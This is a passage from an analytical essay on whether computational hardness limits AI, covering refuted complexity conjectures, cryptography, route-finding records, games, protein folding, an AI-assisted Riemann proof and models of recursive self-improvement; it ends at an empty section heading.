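Researchers had used ETH to prove hundreds of results about how long other problems must take to solve. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) says most of these results need only a small correction. It proposes going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is weaker than ETH and therefore safer. This hypothesis allows the exponent to grow a little more slowly than *n*, but not as slowly as *n*⁰·⁹⁹ or any other power of *n* below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with it because their exponent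 eventually exceeds *n*⁰·⁹⁹.

When a driver's stops lie on a flat map with straight roads between them, ETH implies that the exponent in the time needed to find the shortest route grows at least in proportion to √*n* (*n*⁰·⁵). Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the exponent still cannot fall to *n*⁰·⁴⁹, so the limit is almost the same.

A few hardness results have been completely overturned. In Cluster Editing, the task is to add or remove at most *k* links in a network so that it splits into groups whose members are all linked to each other. Researchers had used ETH to rule out any method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially in *k*. ETH has since been refuted, and *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives such a method.

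Other problems don't obviously benefit. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses several in which the chosen points of a network must form one connected piece. The natural way to express this as a logical formula takes about *n* log *n* variables instead of *n*, and the extra factor of log *n* outweighs the algorithm's gain.

### Limits that became theorems

Matrix multiplication is a basic operation in scientific computing and neural networks. For two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns, the simplest method takes about *n*³ steps. Faster methods have existed for decades. Google DeepMind lowered the exponent to 2.37117 in August 2026, and OpenAI reduced it to 2.25 in October. In late November, OpenAI proved that no method built from ordinary arithmetic operations can achieve a lower exponent. Gasarch recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on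 the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he thought 2.25 might be the best possible but never imagined that anyone would prove it.

AI systems proved an even more important limit the same month. The *permanent* of a square table of numbers is a sum of products. Each product multiplies one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and the sum includes every such choice. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. If a table has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, its permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. The *determinant* uses the same products but subtracts half of them, so for the two-row table it is *ad* − *bc*. The minus signs make it possible to compute the determinant quickly.

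In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no fast method of this kind. His conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Anthropic and then OpenAI proved it in November 2026. The theorem applies to methods that only add and multiply, and can reuse earlier results, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Anthropic proved that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3), which grows faster than any polynomial.

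But the bound exceeds them only slowly. If the constant is 1, the bound equals *n*² for a table with 256 rows and *n*³ for one with about 134 million rows. The proof therefore establishes a minimum number of operations, but that minimum is far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known methods take.

### Could P still equal NP?

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that readers shouldn't expect AI to settle it soon. He thinks the problem needs new techniques that AI won't find by itself. OpenAI had released solutions to 372 open problems in October, but Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP closer to being solved.

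His past forecasts suggest some caution. In 2016, he wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* that researchers couldn't be completely confident of several conjectures but were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. One was a stronger version of ETH, which was disproved along with ETH ten years later. Another was the unique games conjecture, which OpenAI proved in October 2026. That proof strengthened the case for another limit, which applies, for example, when a museum wants to post as few guards as possible so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee noticeably fewer than twice the minimum number of guards.

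Part of the case for P ≠ NP is that people have looked for fast methods for decades and found none. The case for ETH was similar, but after 27 years an AI system found an algorithm that people had missed. This makes human failure to find a method weaker evidence that none exists. But the evidence for P ≠ NP is much broader, because a fast method for any one of tens of thousands of NP-complete problems would prove P = NP.

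Even a proof that P equals NP might have no practical use. A method that took *n*¹⁰⁰ steps for *n* stops would be polynomial, but for 100 stops it would need 10²⁰⁰ steps, more than the number of possible routes. A proof that P and NP differ may also give no idea of how large a problem a clever machine can solve in a day. The complexity argument depends on that size, which can't be worked out from the conjecture or from the recent refutations of stronger related conjectures.

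### Cryptography

Secret codes depend on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. Computers generate keys at random, so a code is useless unless nearly every key is hard to break. NP-hardness guarantees only that some cases are hard, and nobody has shown that P ≠ NP would be enough to make secure codes possible. Cryptographers rely on particular problems that seem hard on average. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

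Assumptions about average cases can fail in ways that matter in practice. Anthropic reported that Claude, which had previously found mistakes in how programmers implemented codes, could now find mathematical flaws in the codes themselves. It found one in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic estimated that the attack cut the work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ units to 2³⁸. At a billion units a second, that would reduce the time from 585 years to under five minutes.

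The damage was limited because HAWK was not yet in use and, as Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out, the attack still takes exponential time. For the next version up, the estimated work needed to break it fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which remains far out of reach. As long as an attack takes exponential time, designers can usually restore security with longer keys. But unlike the refutation of ETH, the attack gave a large speedup on problems small enough to fit in a computer. Designers keep keys short for convenience, so an attack that cuts the exponent by a third or a half can make a code breakable.

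Kearns and Valiant's theorem about the limits of learning assumes that codes are secure. An attack that defeated the hard problems behind codes in general, and not just one design, would therefore weaken some of those limits.

### What quantum computers could change

Quantum computers use the physics of very small systems to do some calculations in far fewer steps than ordinary computers need. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method that splits a number into its prime factors in polynomial time. A large enough quantum computer could therefore break many of the codes in use today, and designers are replacing them with codes based on problems for which nobody knows a fast quantum method.

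For NP-hard problems, the known gain is much smaller. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can search *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps, and other researchers proved that no quantum method can do better if it can only test possibilities one by one. A problem with *n* true-or-false variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so the search takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps, which still grows exponentially. A quantum computer that performed a billion steps a second could search every assignment of 92 variables in a day, compared with 46 for an ordinary machine of the same speed.

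A quantum method might do better by using the structure of a problem, as Shor's algorithm does, but most researchers doubt that any could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. They are unlikely to prove this soon, because a quantum computer can do everything an ordinary one can, so the proof would also show that P and NP differ.

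## Do hardness results limit performance on real problems?

If P and NP differ, some problems stay hard for every mind, and faster hardware helps little with them. The table shows how much extra computing helps, depending on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. The last row describes a game like chess, where a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the work by about 35.

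| Steps for a problem of size *n* | 1,000 times more computing | A million times more | A trillion times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 1,000 times larger | a million times larger | a trillion times larger |
| *n*² | 32 times larger | 1,000 times larger | a million times larger |
| *n*³ | 10 times larger | 100 times larger | 10,000 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 10 more items | 20 more items | 40 more items |
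| 35ⁿ (*n* turns of look-ahead) | 2 more turns | 4 more turns | 8 more turns |

The complexity argument is strongest for the last two rows. Walsh points out that even exponential progress in hardware is not enough for problems like these. If computers double in speed every two years, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle one more item every two years. A method that tries every order of a driver's stops needs 18 times as much computing for 18 stops as for 17, which would take more than eight years of such progress.

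But the table assumes that the machine keeps using the same method and must solve the hardest cases exactly. Real problems are often less demanding. Walsh accepts that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, while AI mostly relies on heuristics. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists seven ways to get around a hard problem, several of which work very well.

### Huge problems that turn out to be easy

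A *SAT solver* is a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, such as a guest list that satisfies every party rule. It rarely has to try every list. Take the earlier rules that Ann or Ben comes, that Ann stays away or Cara comes, and that Ben or Cara stays away. If the solver first guesses that Ann comes, the second rule means Cara must come and the third means Ben must stay away, so one guess settles the whole list. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which choices caused it and adds a rule against that combination, so it doesn't repeat the mistake elsewhere in the search.

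*Complexity no Bar to AI* cites tests from 2012 in which the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen rewrote planning problems as logical formulas. The formula for one satellite scheduling problem had 19.89 million variables and about 70 million clauses. The number of possible assignments has about six million digits, but his program found a solution without having to undo a single choice. For an airport traffic problem, it proved that no 65-step plan existed and found an 85-step plan. These results don't show whether a plan of some length in between would work.

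The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, gives several reasons why hardness often matters less in practice than in theory. Real problems tend to have symmetries or other structure that makes them easy. People often need only a better answer than their competitors have. They also abandon most lines of thought long before reaching a hard case, usually without noticing, because they sense the search would be hopeless. But he warns that asking for the very best answer often leads us straight to the hard cases.

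### How close are computers to the shortest route?

The delivery driver's problem shows how much easier it is to find a nearly perfect answer than a perfect one. Mathematicians can measure how close a route is to the shortest without knowing the shortest one. They give each link between two stops a value of 1 if the route uses it and 0 if it doesn't. The driver arrives at each stop once and leaves once, so the values of the links at each stop add up to 2. The values of the links between any group of stops and the rest must add up to at least 2, or the route would break into separate loops.

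A computer can find the smallest total length these rules allow if it can also use fractions of a link, such as half. Every real route obeys the same rules, so no route can be shorter than this total. Researchers add more rules to raise the total until it is close to the length of the best route they have found. To close the remaining gap, they split the problem in two, for example into routes that use a certain link and routes that don't, and repeat the process on each part.

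The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists the records for a round trip through 1,904,711 places around the world. The shortest known tour, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is 7,515,756 kilometres long, and no tour can be shorter than 7,512,218 kilometres. Nagata's tour is therefore at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible one. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives 0.0474% by 2007, but that figure combines a lower limit from 2007 with a tour from 2011. Nagata beat the previous record by only 44 metres, and improvements since September 2003 total about 1,530 kilometres, or 0.02%.

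Proving that a tour is the shortest takes far more work than finding it. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes a tour of 81,998 South Korean bars, which can be visited in so many orders that the count has more than 367,000 digits. An hour after receiving the data, the route-finding expert Keld Helsgaun had a tour within 0.09% of the shortest length, and by the next day he had the shortest tour. Proving that nothing shorter existed took three months and the equivalent of 44 years on a single processor core. For some problems, the best tour found has still not been proved shortest. The university's *250,000 Stars* describes a tour of about 979,419 parsecs that is known only to be at most 4.2 parsecs longer than the shortest possible.

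Better methods account for most of the progress on exact solutions. According to the University of Waterloo, the largest tour solved exactly grew from 49 cities in 1954 to 85,900 points in 2006. With a method whose work doubles with each added city, a trillionfold gain in computing would have allowed only 40 more cities. The Korean tour had far more stops than a 2018 tour of 49,687 British pubs but took less than a fifth of the processor time. The team had chosen more carefully how to split the problem, though the university says luck may also have played a part.

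These results count against the premise that hard problems are solvable only at small sizes. But they also mean that a cleverer route planner could improve very little on existing software, because 0.0471% of a 200-kilometre round is only 94 metres. In experiments, people who draw routes by eye through a few dozen dots usually produce routes a few per cent longer than the shortest possible one. Humans could therefore do somewhat better on this task, but existing software already achieves nearly all of that improvement.

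### Randomness, structure and easier problems

Random choices can also save time. To test whether a 300-digit number is prime, a computer can pick a smaller number at random and do a quick calculation with it. If the large number isn't prime, the calculation reveals this at least three times out of four. After 20 rounds, the chance of missing it is below one in a trillion. But randomness probably can't make NP-hard problems easy. Aaronson believes that if a computer can solve a yes-or-no problem in polynomial time with random choices, it can also do so without them. He is almost as sure of this as he is that P and NP differ.

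Noticing the structure of a problem can make a much bigger difference. Suppose a host wants to seat 21 guests on 20 chairs, with one guest per chair. Anyone who counts can see that this is impossible. But if we write the problem as a logical formula, with a variable for each pairing of a guest and a chair, an ordinary SAT solver gets stuck because it has no way to count. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning such solvers use takes exponentially many steps on problems like this one. A more intelligent mind may be more likely to notice when a different method could replace an impractically long search with a one-line argument.

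A third approach is to change the problem. A robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around a warehouse, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. A delivery firm can install parcel lockers and reduce a driver's 200 stops to 20. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* uses possibilities like these to argue that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or humans.

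One reader of that post objected that intelligence must ultimately consist of trying one possibility after another, as evolution does. Someone pointed out in reply that people designed engines and computer chips after trying only a tiny fraction of the possible designs, while evolution produced neither in billions of years. If we didn't know that chips were possible, we might have guessed that designing one would take an impossible amount of trial and error.

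### Where the ways round stop working

Complexity theory does have practical implications, partly because even approximate answers can be hard to guarantee. Suppose each rule for a party names three guests, and a coin toss decides whether each guest comes. A rule fails only if all three coins land the wrong way, which happens one time in eight, so the tosses satisfy 7/8 of the rules on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P equals NP, no fast (polynomial-time) method can guarantee noticeably more than 7/8 on the worst cases, even when some guest list satisfies every rule.

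The difficulty of the driver's problem depends on the map. On a flat map with straight roads, polynomial-time methods can guarantee a route within any chosen percentage of the shortest. But if the cost of each link can be any number, as with air fares, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a route within even a thousand times the minimum cost, unless P equals NP. Walsh's warning about the limits of heuristics applies to guarantees like these, but a heuristic can still do well in practice, as the world tour shows.

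Other problems are hard even in typical cases. Aaronson gives the example of random formulas with at least four variables in each clause and just enough clauses that a solution may or may not exist. Solvers can struggle with a typical formula of this kind, even one of modest size. With far fewer clauses, solutions are plentiful and a solver soon finds one, while with far more, contradictions are easier to find.

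In Aaronson's other example, the approximate shortest vector problem, the task is to find a very short step between two points of a regular grid in many dimensions. A fast method for typical cases would also give a fast method for the worst ones, so if the worst cases are hard, typical ones are too. Cryptographers use problems of this kind to make codes.

Encryption also shows the limits of changing the problem. A complexity theorist who discussed *Complexity no Bar to AI* with Branwen online accepted many of his objections but thought that some problems are hard in practice. For example, the theorist said, two people could probably keep their messages secret from a superintelligence by using simple devices that only edit and encrypt text. Branwen replied that an attacker could hack the device instead of breaking the code, or pick up signals from the keyboard. The theorist answered that the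 attacker would then need physical access, which people know how to prevent. If they do prevent it, the difficulty of breaking the code limits what a superior mind can do.

### Hard for humans too

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's observation that if P and NP differ, that plausibly limits brains as well as computers. He writes that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, since they would only need better heuristics than the imperfect ones humans inherited from evolution.

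The theorist who debated Branwen made a similar point about Go. For a randomly chosen position, there is almost certainly no practical way to work out who should win, perhaps even with a quantum computer the size of the galaxy. But a program can beat people without working this out, because people can't do it either. Branwen replied that this doesn't fully answer the complexity argument, since machines and humans could still be equally good at a task that neither can do perfectly.

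We can only tell whether they are equally good by comparing their results. The table does this for six tasks whose general versions are computationally hard.

| Task | Hardness of the general problem | Best humans | Best machines | Machines' distance from perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest round trip | NP-hard | a few per cent too long by eye, with dozens of stops | near-perfect with nearly two million stops | at most 0.0471% on the world tour |
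| Draughts | exponential time | almost unbeatable | perfect | none |
| Chess | exponential time | rating of 2882 | rating of about 3640 | none with seven pieces or fewer, otherwise unknown |
| Go | at least as hard as PSPACE | well below machines | far above professionals | unknown, but not zero |
| Protein structure | NP-hard in simplified models | months or years of laboratory work | typical error below the width of an atom | small for many proteins, larger for others |
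| Mathematical proof | no algorithm settles every statement | no accepted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years | a proof of about 60,000 pages | unknown |

The hardness results for all three games concern versions in which the board can be any size. People play on boards of a fixed size, so a computer could in principle solve each of those games completely.

### Games

Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta solved draughts in 2007, after 18 years of work, and showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995. Measured by results, the best human therefore had almost no room to improve. Draughts is an example of the strong limit, but it doesn't support the complexity argument, because Tinsley got close to the maximum on an ordinary board that was easy enough for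 him to master, not because a hard problem held everyone back equally.

In chess, computers have solved every position with seven pieces or fewer, including the kings. They build tables by starting from all the checkmates and working backwards, marking each position from which a player can force one. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of these tables, used an early one to test the American grandmaster Walter Browne in the late 1970s. Browne had a king and queen against the computer's king and rook, and could have won within 31 moves with perfect play. He failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allowed. After studying the table's play, he tried again and won on the fiftieth move. So a grandmaster fell well short of perfect play even with only four pieces on the board.

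Nobody knows how far the best chess programs are from perfect play with all 32 pieces on the board. Their ratings are above some estimates of a perfect player's rating. When two leading programs start from the normal opening position, they nearly always draw, which suggests that they seldom make a losing mistake. But programs that learned chess in similar ways may share weaknesses that none of them exploits.

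By 2018, according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a human partner no longer improved a Go program's performance. A few years later, however, researchers trained a program specifically to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to win by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the same method and won 14 of 15 games in 2023. Programs of that period could therefore beat any professional in ordinary play and still be far from perfect.

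Exhaustive search could not have produced this lead over humans, since a million times more computing lets a program search only about four turns deeper in chess. Chess programs skip most lines of play. Once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the others. At best, this shortcut alone doubles the search depth, so the same increase in computing adds about eight turns. Programs also learn to judge positions without playing them out. Nathan Myhrvold, the former Microsoft executive, mentioned chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes, but Branwen points out that both games are hard in the same way that Myhrvold thought would protect mathematicians.

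### Proteins and molecules

Ramez Naam took his main example in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* from chemistry. He listed protein folding, the behaviour of drugs in the body and the design of new materials as problems that were still difficult. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In a simplified model, the chain is a string of two kinds of bead on a grid, and the task is to fold it so that as many beads of one kind as possible are brought together. A chain of 100 beads has more than 10⁶⁰ possible shapes. Computer scientists proved in 1998 that this task is NP-hard.

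Before AI solved much of the problem, people usually found a protein's shape by experiment, which could take months or years. In 2011 players of the online puzzle game Foldit, judging shapes by eye, took only weeks to produce a good model of a virus enzyme whose structure researchers had failed to find for over a decade. In a blind test in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 placed the backbones of proteins with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

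AlphaFold learned to do this from more than 100,000 known structures and from the history of evolution, without solving the general problem or simulating the physics. If two distant parts of a chain tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch in the folded protein. Proteins in living things are also a special group, because a chain that couldn't fold reliably would have been little use to an organism.

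Aaronson, in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, doubts that protein folding, soap bubbles or any of the other physical processes he considers can solve NP-hard problems efficiently. If he is right, the proteins that cells fold must be fairly easy cases. AlphaFold could exploit the same fact, which is why the NP-hardness of the simplified model of folding was a poor guide to how well AlphaFold would do.

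The rest of Naam's example has held up better. AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's final shape but not how the protein reached it, and it did worse on flexible proteins and on those with few known relatives. Exact simulation is still possible only for the smallest molecules. In quantum theory, describing *n* particles that can each be in two states generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 particles. An ordinary computer that stores all these numbers would need about a trillion times more computing to handle just 40 more particles.

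Chemists therefore use approximations. Naam says the fastest take about *N*² steps, so a trillionfold gain in computing power allows a system a million times larger. He warns, however, that the answers may be wrong. *Complexity no Bar to AI* suggests that a quantum computer could help, since it also follows quantum rules. Quantum computers probably have limits too, because finding the lowest-energy state of an arbitrary group of interacting particles is NP-hard.

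Naam's updated essay also revises his calculation, which rests on an analogy between chemistry and the design of minds. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could now design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next would gain 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking, with the total improvement levelling off at a doubling. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that the calculation holds the amount of computing fixed. If the machines could also add hardware, progress would not have to stop at a doubling, though each step would need more hardware than the last. Work on protein structure suggests another weakness in the analogy, because progress there depended on a method that avoided the difficult calculation.

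### Mathematics

Myhrvold qualified his prediction about mathematicians' jobs with "at least for now". The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. According to one version, the number of primes up to *n* differs from a simple estimate by an amount that grows hardly faster than √*n*. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. The estimate is about 38,000 too high, and √*n* is a million.

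On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with the company's Claude models. It is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning.

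Few people had expected this so soon. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A group of skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2026. (There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and the Riemann hypothesis is one of them.)

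The proof also tests Dean and Naibo's view that AI's successes in mathematics come from brute force. A computer checking one number after another could have disproved the Riemann hypothesis if it were false, but could never have proved it. It also could not have found the proof by trying every possible text in order of length, because with an alphabet of 50 symbols, a million times more computing extends the search by only three or four characters. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

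Aaronson had already rejected the idea that P ≠ NP would stop computers from replacing human mathematicians, calling it a very common misunderstanding. If P ≠ NP, he wrote, machines that overtake us will lack a general way to automate mathematical discovery, just as we do. Human mathematicians succeed partly because of the questions they choose. They made little progress on Fermat's Last Theorem until they connected it to the well-developed theory of elliptic curves, then proved it within about a decade. He thinks questions such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes are much harder because they have few connections to the rest of mathematics. A machine that knew more mathematics and found more of these connections could outdo every human without a general method.

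Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI couldn't have proved the hypothesis alone, because Alpöge guided the work for months. Alpöge's role supports Myhrvold's prediction that mathematicians would still have work, but not his reason for it. NP-hardness applies to both people and AI, so it can't explain why a person was better than Claude at choosing what to try next.

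The shortest possible proof may be far shorter than the one Alpöge released, since he expects that most of the material in it is unnecessary. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version is about 60,000 pages long and that Alpöge's earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician made public Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof, written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft, and four days later Williams wrote that mathematicians were still working through it.

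In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects people to need years to extract the ideas from Alpöge's proof and explain them in their own terms. No general method can find the length of a theorem's shortest proof within any predictable time, because even a short theorem's shortest proof can be enormously long. We therefore can't say how close humans or machines are to the maximum in mathematics, but the best human mathematicians working without AI were clearly below it.

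## Do small gains in problem-solving have only small effects?

A perfect route planner would probably shorten a 200-kilometre delivery round by less than 100 metres. The last steps of the complexity argument are that other gains in problem-solving are equally minor and that their rewards hardly matter in the long run, even when many AIs earn them.

### Contests and chains of decisions

A sprinter who wins by a hundredth of a second gets the same gold medal as one who wins by a full second. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that small advantages often bring large rewards in business too. Suppose a delivery firm takes in £100 million a year and spends £97 million. If better planning software cuts its costs by 1%, its profit rises from £3 million to almost £4 million. The gain may not last, because rivals can buy the same software and lower their prices.

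Other advantages grow with time. An investor who earns 7% a year turns £1,000 into about £29,000 over 50 years, while one who earns 8% ends up with about £47,000.

Branwen's most precise example is chess. A player whose rating is *d* points above an opponent's can expect this average score per game, with 1 for a win and a half for a draw:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In 2016 the top chess program, Komodo, had a rating of 3358, which is 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882. Since 10^(−476/400) is about 0.065, Komodo's expected score against Carlsen at his peak is 1/1.065, or about 0.94. If we ignore draws and treat 0.94 as the chance of winning each game, the chance of winning a best-of-five match is:

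0.94³ × (1 + 3 × 0.06 + 6 × 0.06²) ≈ 0.998

The terms in the bracket cover matches that end after three, four and five games. Carlsen would win about one game in 16 but only one match in 500.

Small differences in reliability matter even more in a long task that one mistake can ruin. A worker who gets 99% of steps right has about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000 steps without an error. For a worker who gets 99.9% right, the chance is better than one in three. An observer would hardly notice the difference between the two workers on any single step. The effect is smaller in many real tasks, because people can spot a mistake and correct it.

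Advantages also multiply when a result depends on several abilities. If a scientist's output is the product of five abilities, one who is 10% better at each produces 61% more.

A comparison of animal brains suggests that extra neurons can have large effects even when each adds less than the one before. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, but it doesn't seem 11 times as clever. Humans have about 113 times as many as a cat. Branwen infers that returns diminished along the way, yet humans have transformed the planet. Culture accounts for much of that, so the comparison doesn't show what extra neurons would achieve alone.

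### Many copies of one mind

An AI could change the world without solving any problem that humans can't, if it were easy to copy. Producing a human Go champion takes at least 15 years of training and selection from millions of children, whereas anyone who has a champion program can copy it to another computer. Branwen argues that millions or billions of digital minds with ordinary human abilities would transform society through their numbers alone.

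How much the copies add depends on the work. *rebooting the singularity* is a forum post about a paper that its author wrote with Tom Davidson of Forethought Research. In the discussion that followed, the post's author compared copying an imaginary AI researcher called Ava with hiring more engineers. A company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original, and the copies could retrain and develop their own ideas. A critic agreed that a few copies would be worth about as much as the same number of Avas, but expected a company of thousands to become a "groupthink factory" in which everyone had the same blind spots.

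Any number of copies of a weaker mind may fail to replace a stronger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Standard economic models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. In his own model, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. Extra copies speed up the tasks that AI can already do, but the remaining tasks soon limit the pace of research.

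### When an advantage stops growing

Luck can limit even a perfect player. Suppose a coin toss decides nine games out of ten and the better player always wins the tenth. The perfect player then wins only 55% of games, and no further increase in intelligence can raise that figure. The perfect player's chance of winning a match is 59% if it is best of five, about 84% if it is best of 101, and 99.9% if it is best of 1,001. Luck therefore matters less to an agent that can try many times for similar stakes, such as an insurance company, than to a general who fights one decisive battle.

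In a solved game such as draughts, a perfect player gains nothing from extra intelligence. An imperfect player also gains less from improving once they win nearly every game. An extra 100 rating points raises a chess player's expected score from 50% to 64% against a previously equal opponent. Against an opponent who was already 700 points weaker, the score rises only from 98.3% to 99.0%.

One participant in a discussion of the forum post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* suggests that success on any particular task follows the same S-shaped curve. Extra ability hardly helps at first because the task is too hard, then helps a great deal, and finally helps little because there is little left to gain. If this is right, the effect of a small gain in intelligence depends on how hard the task is. The delivery driver's route is near the top of the curve, so a small gain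 has little effect there, as the complexity argument concludes, but the reason is that little improvement remains, not that the problem is computationally hard.

### Naam's arithmetic

Small gains would matter most if they built up in AI research, because better AI could help design still better AI. Naam uses a calculation to argue that such gains would soon run out.

In his model, designing a mind of level *N* takes *N*² units of effort. If a machine can put in twice as much effort as its builders did, it can design a successor √2 (about 1.41) times its own level. The table shows this calculation for each successive machine.

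| Designer or design | Level | Gain over its designer |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | |
| First machine | 2 | 100% |
| Second machine | 2.83 | 41% |
| Third machine | 3.36 | 19% |
| Fourth machine | 3.67 | 9% |
| Limit | 4 | |

Each machine multiplies its designer's level by the square root of the previous multiplier. After the first machine, the multipliers are 2 to the power of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These exponents add up to 1, so all the later machines together only double the level once more.

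Naam originally gave a figure of 70% for the first machine's successor, in a guest post that *Are we headed for a Singularity?* quoted in February 2014, but he had mistakenly divided by √2 instead of multiplying. Diminishing returns make each gain smaller without turning it into a loss. As *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects, the machine could do better than 70% by copying itself.

The corrected total depends heavily on how fast the difficulty grows. If designing a mind takes *N*³ units of effort, the later machines improve on the first by only 41% in total. If it takes *N* to the power of 1.5, they reach four times the first machine's level, and with *N* to the power of 1.1, about a thousand times. The gains shrink and the total has a limit in all three cases, but a limit of a thousand times the first machine's level would hardly be a reason to expect small effects.

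### What the model holds fixed

Branwen mainly objects that Naam gives every generation the same resources. For the level to keep doubling, the hardware would have to double with each generation, so ten doublings would require about a thousand times the original hardware. That is a large increase, but companies and governments do sometimes increase their computing power a thousandfold. Cheaper hardware would also help. If computing became a hundred times cheaper every decade, an AI that needed 10,000 computers at first would need one after 20 years.

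Naam also assumes that each machine designs its successor from scratch. If a machine could instead start from its own design, it would only have to do the extra work. At level 100, each further step would take about ten times as much work as at level 10, but the machine could also do ten times as much. Its level would rise at a steady rate, with no limit and no extra hardware. Naam's ceiling therefore depends on his assumptions about resources and starting points as well as on the difficulty of design.

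His evidence from real organisations is more persuasive. Intel used tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. Computing power kept doubling, but each doubling took about as long as the last. This is good evidence that not every self-improving system must accelerate, but poor evidence that the gains quickly run out, because decades of doublings produced an enormous improvement.

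### How fast could improvement go?

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a more general equation:

*Ȧ* = *kAʳ*

Here *A* is an AI's ability, *Ȧ* is the rate at which it rises, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *r* determines how strongly current ability affects further progress.

| *r* | How ability grows | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | more and more slowly, without stopping | 4 times as long as the last |
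| 0 | by a fixed amount each year | twice as long as the last |
| 1 | by a fixed percentage each year | the same as the last |
| 2 | by a rising percentage each year | half as long as the last |

When *r* is above 1, the doublings speed up so much that ability becomes infinite in a finite time. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, this happens after two years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinite ability. An equation like this can still describe growth well until a factor it omits dominates.

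Economists get a value for *r* by asking how research responds to two obstacles. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and good ideas get harder to find. If multiplying the number of researchers by 100 makes progress only 10 times faster, the output of research grows with the number of researchers to the power of 1/2. Economists call this power *λ*, and they use *β* for how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and *A* measures how efficiently they use those computers, then:

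*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

Growth accelerates whenever *λ* is greater than *β*, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. But Ord points out that this is a model of growing efficiency, not growing intelligence, because the number of AI researchers increases while their quality stays the same.

### The time each cycle takes

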